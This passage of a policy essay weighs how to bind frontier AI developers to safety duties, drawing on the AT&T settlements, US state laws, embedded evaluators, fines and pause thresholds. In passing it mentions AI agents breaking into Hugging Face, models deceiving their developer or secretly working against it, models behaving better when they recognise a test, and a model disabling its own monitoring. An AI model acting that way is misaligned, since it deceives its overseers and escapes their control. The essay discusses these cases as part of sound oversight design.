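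A joint pause could also be profitable for the company with the best current model, because it would have more time to charge high prices. That company would therefore have a reason to judge everyone's next model dangerous. An exemption should let independent evaluators decide whether to pause, using published tests, and should end each pause on a fixed date unless they find that the danger remains. The exemption should not cover agreements about prices or customers.

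Coordination would not bind foreign developers, and an American company that disagreed with the others could refuse to take part. Zuckerberg's response to Amodei suggests that Meta might. A legal requirement would apply to every developer in the country, including those that disagreed, and would carry no antitrust risk. It would also be easier to undo than a monopoly. If Congress decided that a pause had been a mistake, it could repeal the requirement, and the competing developers would still exist.

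## Writing and enforcing safety obligations

A law that orders a developer to pause has to specify which findings trigger the pause, who makes them, and what happens if the developer carries on. The Bell System's terms offer little guidance because they governed price, service and competition. When AT&T broke them, it usually hurt customers or competitors, who could sue for damages. An AI catastrophe could kill people who had never dealt with the developer, and damages could not make up for their deaths. The telephone industry's closest equivalent to a safety clause was the FCC's certification of equipment, which dealt with hazards that engineers could measure. Safety clauses for an AI developer would be new, and they would have to work before anyone was hurt.

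### What the law already requires

California has the oldest of three similar state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

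New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits (DLA Piper, 2026). The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the state laws because its strictest duties apply at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting among the duties common to these laws.

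| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York | From January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | In stages, 2027 and 2028 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | No general duty | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

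The state laws mostly hold a developer to standards it writes itself. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the California law required only that it publish the change and a justification within 30 days. None of the three states requires a developer to get a model's safety approved before release. A California Assembly committee analysis called the California bill "very light-touch", and the bill was much narrower than one the governor had vetoed the year before.

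The definitions also leave gaps. In California and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The state fines are tiny for a large company. A developer with $25 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 21 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $750 million.

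### An illustrative agreement

Suppose a developer of that size asks the federal government to keep new domestic competitors out of its market for five years, and the government agrees if the developer meets six conditions. The terms and figures in this table are invented.

| Clause | Measure | Inspector | Likely evasion | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Evaluators get the model, with and without its filters, 45 days before release or wide internal use | Evaluators chosen by a federal agency and paid from a levy on the developer | Changing the model after the tests | Withdrawal of the model and a fine of 2 percent of revenue |
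| Security | A hired team tries to steal the weights every year and fails | Government security specialists | Keeping copies at a partner's data centre | No larger training run until the developer fixes the fault |
| Incident reports | The agency and any victims hear within 72 hours of a theft of weights or a break-in by a model | The agency, with access to the developer's logs | Looking less hard for incidents | A daily fine, doubled if an outsider finds the incident first |
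| Safety research | 2 percent of revenue and 10 percent of each year's computing power | Accountants and a panel of researchers | Relabelling product work as safety | Twice the shortfall, paid to outside researchers |
| Pause | Work on a model stops for 60 days if it exceeds a published limit | The evaluators, with an appeal to the agency | Retaking a test until the model passes | A licence for one more competitor |
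| Access | Comparable customers get the same price, speed and release date | The agency, acting on complaints | Calling a competitor dangerous | Damages and an order to supply |

The access clause would use the earlier test for refusals, and the pause clause would override it.

#### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have begun to try the first clause voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic gave company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it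 thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is to place a team of six in the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be cut but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge, which he takes to mean employee-level access.

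An evaluator who has to ask for each document will mostly find what the developer already suspects. Outsiders often learn which documents to ask for by talking to employees, who have to feel safe having those conversations. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it. The agreement should protect any employee who answers an evaluator's questions, because general whistleblower protections may not cover someone who is only being helpful.

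It also matters who pays the evaluators. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had objected to such commercial ties in an open letter. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payments that depend on the results. It is unclear whether a joint business group counts as a financial interest. If an agency chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy, the developer could not reward a lenient one with more work.

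To stop the developer from changing a model after its tests, evaluators could record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change, and check it against the model on sale. Developers update their models often, so the agency would need a faster test for small changes.

Evaluators must also be able to tell the regulator what they found. Illinois lets a developer redact trade secrets and security information from the published audit report, and the state itself appears to get only a redacted copy. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, finds a similar problem in a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June. Under the blueprint, she writes, a developer would write its own framework and report and decide what to leave out, using categories "broad enough to absorb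 almost anything". She recommends that the developer file a complete version with a regulator in confidence.

#### Theft, incidents and spending

A yearly attempt to steal the weights measures security better than a checklist does, though a failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't steal them. The government should choose the date without telling the developer, and the test should cover every company that holds a copy.

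Reporting deadlines can reward poor monitoring. The 72 hours in Illinois begin when a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company that monitors its models poorly starts the clock later. OpenAI, for instance, was slow to trace the July attack to its own agents. A reporting clause therefore needs a duty to monitor, which OpenAI has endorsed. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also supports prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a company's models breach. It limits this to cases in which a model materially gets into, changes or destroys protected systems or confidential information, and a developer could dispute what "materially" means. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents it covers.

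Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An average of $200 million a year would be 0.8 percent of the imagined developer's revenue, almost the same share as Bell's operating companies paid towards research. The agreement's 2 percent would be $500 million a year. The agreement also resets the share of computing power each year, which avoids the flaw in OpenAI's 2023 promise of a share of the computing power it had at the time.

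#### When to pause

A pause clause needs a numerical threshold. In the UK's simulated tests for unauthorised attacks, for example, a limit of attacks in 10 percent of runs would have paused Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing a limit means judging how much risk to accept, and officials should do that before they know which product it will delay.

Retests could undermine the limit. Suppose evaluators run 100 simulations, and the developer has to pause a model that attacks an unauthorised target in more than ten of them. A model whose true rate is 12 percent would pass about a third of the time by luck. If the developer could repeat the test three times and keep the best result, the model would pass about 70 percent of the time. Counting all 300 runs together would remove most of that advantage.

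Other evasions are harder to prevent. A developer could train the model on problems like those in the test, or the model might recognise the test and behave better than usual. Evaluators could keep some tests secret and compare the results with records of how the model behaves in the company's daily work, which is another reason for evaluators to work inside the company. Khan also warns that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. The agreement could instead name particular events, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, but a list would miss dangers nobody had thought of.

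#### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of discovery × fine > gain from the breach

Suppose the developer earns an extra $200 million by skipping the evaluation and releasing a model a month early, and the agency has an even chance of finding out. The fine has to exceed $400 million for skipping the evaluation to be unprofitable on average. The agreement's fine of 2 percent of revenue, or $500 million, would be enough, as would the European maximum. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have fined developers up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The fine for a single violation lasting a month would be at most about $30 million.

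With better inspection, a smaller fine can deter the breach. If the agency were 90 percent likely to discover it, a fine of about $225 million would be enough.

### Letter, decree, statute or licence

The same six clauses would bind a developer more or less tightly depending on the legal form they took.

| Instrument | What makes it binding | How the terms change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
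| Letter | Reputation and fear of something worse | The company can change its mind | No penalty |
| Consent decree | A court's power to punish contempt | A judge approves the change | Needs a lawsuit first |
| Statute with an agency | Fines and orders | New rules, or a new act of Congress | Slow to pass, and depends on a budget |
| Revocable licence | A ban on operating without one | New conditions at renewal | Revocation may be too drastic to use |

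The White House Accord on Super Intelligence resembles the Kingsbury letter. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

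On 3 December, officials and the companies set a date of 31 December for each company to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor, and 31 January 2027 for it to have minimum standards for its controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January as well. These dates are an improvement, since anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies choose their auditors and write the standards, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a date.

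The pledges to embed evaluators are also letters, though more detailed than the accord. METR's access at Anthropic goes further than any American statute requires, and Anthropic could end it. Kingsbury wrote his letter in response to a threatened lawsuit. The companies that signed the accord faced public anger and an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but Trump had praised them for policing themselves.

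A developer can make a pledge enforceable by copying it into the framework it publishes in California, because the state can then fine the developer for breaking it. But the fine is at most $1 million, and the developer can amend the framework.

A consent decree would carry much more force. A judge can hold a company in contempt, and federal judges keep their jobs when a new president takes office. Greene's court could also adjust the 1982 settlement as the industry changed. But the government first needs a plausible case. An antitrust suit would naturally produce terms about competitors, and a court might hesitate to approve a safety clause unrelated to the alleged offence. The FTC often ends investigations with agreed orders, and a developer that had misled the public about its safety work might accept outside evaluation as part of one. Greene's doubts about court-appointed supervisors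 also apply here, since a judge would have to bring in technical staff from elsewhere.

Congress could give an agency both the staff and the authority. The June draft would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models with developers' consent, in statute with $300 million over three years. Its annual budget would have been 0.4 percent of the imagined developer's revenue. Illinois funds its regulator more reliably by dividing the estimated cost of administering the law among the large developers, whose fees do not depend on a yearly vote.

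An agency's power depends heavily on what happens when it does nothing. OpenAI's blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation ran past a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by missing deadlines. Khan reports that Anthropic proposed a different system a week later, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Under a licence, the developer must wait for the agency to finish, which protects the public but could hold up a careful company because the agency is short of staff. A short deadline, with one extension if the evaluators explain what they still need to test, would divide the burden of delay more fairly between the developer and the public.

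Illinois has come closest to requiring a licence. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, but the state does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a negligible sum for a large developer.

For the imagined agreement, a statute should set the duties and create the agency, and a licence should contain the terms specific to the developer. The statute should also specify which agency interprets those terms, to avoid a clash like the one in 1981 between the Department of Justice and the FCC. Officials could sign a federal contract instead without going through Congress, but a badly written one could remove existing safety duties, because California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with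 a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### What would bring a developer to the table

An AI developer might fear liability for the harm its models do, as AT&T feared breakup and public ownership in 1913. Khan thinks liability would create consequences for breaching the other duties, though OpenAI's blueprint mentions liability only as a principle. If Congress first made developers clearly liable for severe harm, protection from some lawsuits would be worth much more to them than it is now.

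Developers also want one national set of rules in place of many state ones, and the government can offer that without granting a monopoly. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI accepts outside audits, incident reporting and strong security standards as part of a national framework. Lehane's September essay also calls for shared rules on when development should slow or stop. The executives' stated positions suggest that Congress could get many of the clauses in the agreement without protecting anyone from competition. However, it is easy to support rules in public before they are written, and OpenAI's blueprint leaves out the power to block a release.

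Congress has come close to offering AI companies national rules while asking for little in return. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. This would protect the public better but leave Congress with less to offer companies in exchange for safety obligations.

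The order of events matters more than the exact terms. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to develop. Congress would have given its side of the bargain first, as it did in the Willis-Graham Act. Any protection should start only when the agency can carry out the evaluations.

### Withdrawing protection from a company the state needs

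A threat to cancel the agreement works only if the developer believes the government would carry it out. The Defense Department's support for AT&T before the 1956 settlement shows how depending on a company makes it harder for the government to prosecute it. If the army, hospitals and tax authorities all relied on one developer's models, shutting that developer down would hurt the government at least as much as the company.

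The agreement's penalty for ignoring a pause is milder, because the government would license another competitor and let the developer keep operating. But after five years of protection, there might be no other company with the researchers and computing power to enter, and the government could not carry out the penalty. It could keep a second developer in business from the start by reserving part of its own purchases for that company. This would cost money and make the protection less valuable, but the government probably could not enforce the agreement without a second developer.

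Officials could also hold a copy of the weights in a secure government facility, so that essential services could continue if the developer lost its licence. Keeping another copy would increase the risk of theft, and the copy would go out of date within months unless the developer kept supplying new versions.

### Changes of government

Federal policy changed direction twice in 2026 under one president. In June the administration held back frontier models, and in September it endorsed self-policing, a step that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as going "in the other direction". An interagency group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, and its report could lead to a third change.

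The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are enough to open investigations, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A safety statute would therefore need Republican votes and probably the president's signature, which would make it hard to pass but also hard for a later majority to repeal.

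A hostile administration can weaken a law without repealing it, by leaving posts empty or declining to bring cases. AT&T got easier terms after the Eisenhower administration took over the 1949 suit. The agreement would last longer if someone outside the administration could enforce it. State attorneys general are the obvious candidates, since they answer to different voters. But Illinois and California give enforcement to their attorneys general alone, so a single official in either state can let a breach go unpunished. Allowing customers and injured outsiders to sue would add enforcers, but also weak cases.

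### Revising the terms

The 1956 decree confined AT&T to a field that regulators and technology had reshaped by 1981. An AI agreement could go out of date in a year. For example, the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws will miss dangerous models that need less computing power. California has partly planned for this by requiring one of its departments to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature still has to adopt them.

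Audits have the same timing problem. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release three between annual audits. The June draft asked for an audit every six months, which is better. An older audit of whether a company followed its own procedures can still be accurate, but little can be learned about a new model from tests of the previous one. The agreement therefore requires evaluation for each release instead of at fixed intervals.

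The duties could stay in the statute while the agency kept the test limits and deadlines in a separate schedule. Khan points out that an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before it changes binding requirements. She thinks this process also helps prevent a regulated company from quietly shaping the rules. To deal with a sudden danger, the agency could immediately issue a temporary limit that would expire after 90 days unless the agency had finished the full process.

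Revising the agreement would also let the developer bargain again, possibly from a stronger position. If the old terms continued until both sides agreed on new ones, a developer that had outgrown them could refuse any change. The June draft would have ended both its audit duties and its limits on state law after three years unless Congress renewed them. In the imagined agreement, the protection should expire first while the safety duties continue, so that the developer has to ask for renewal.
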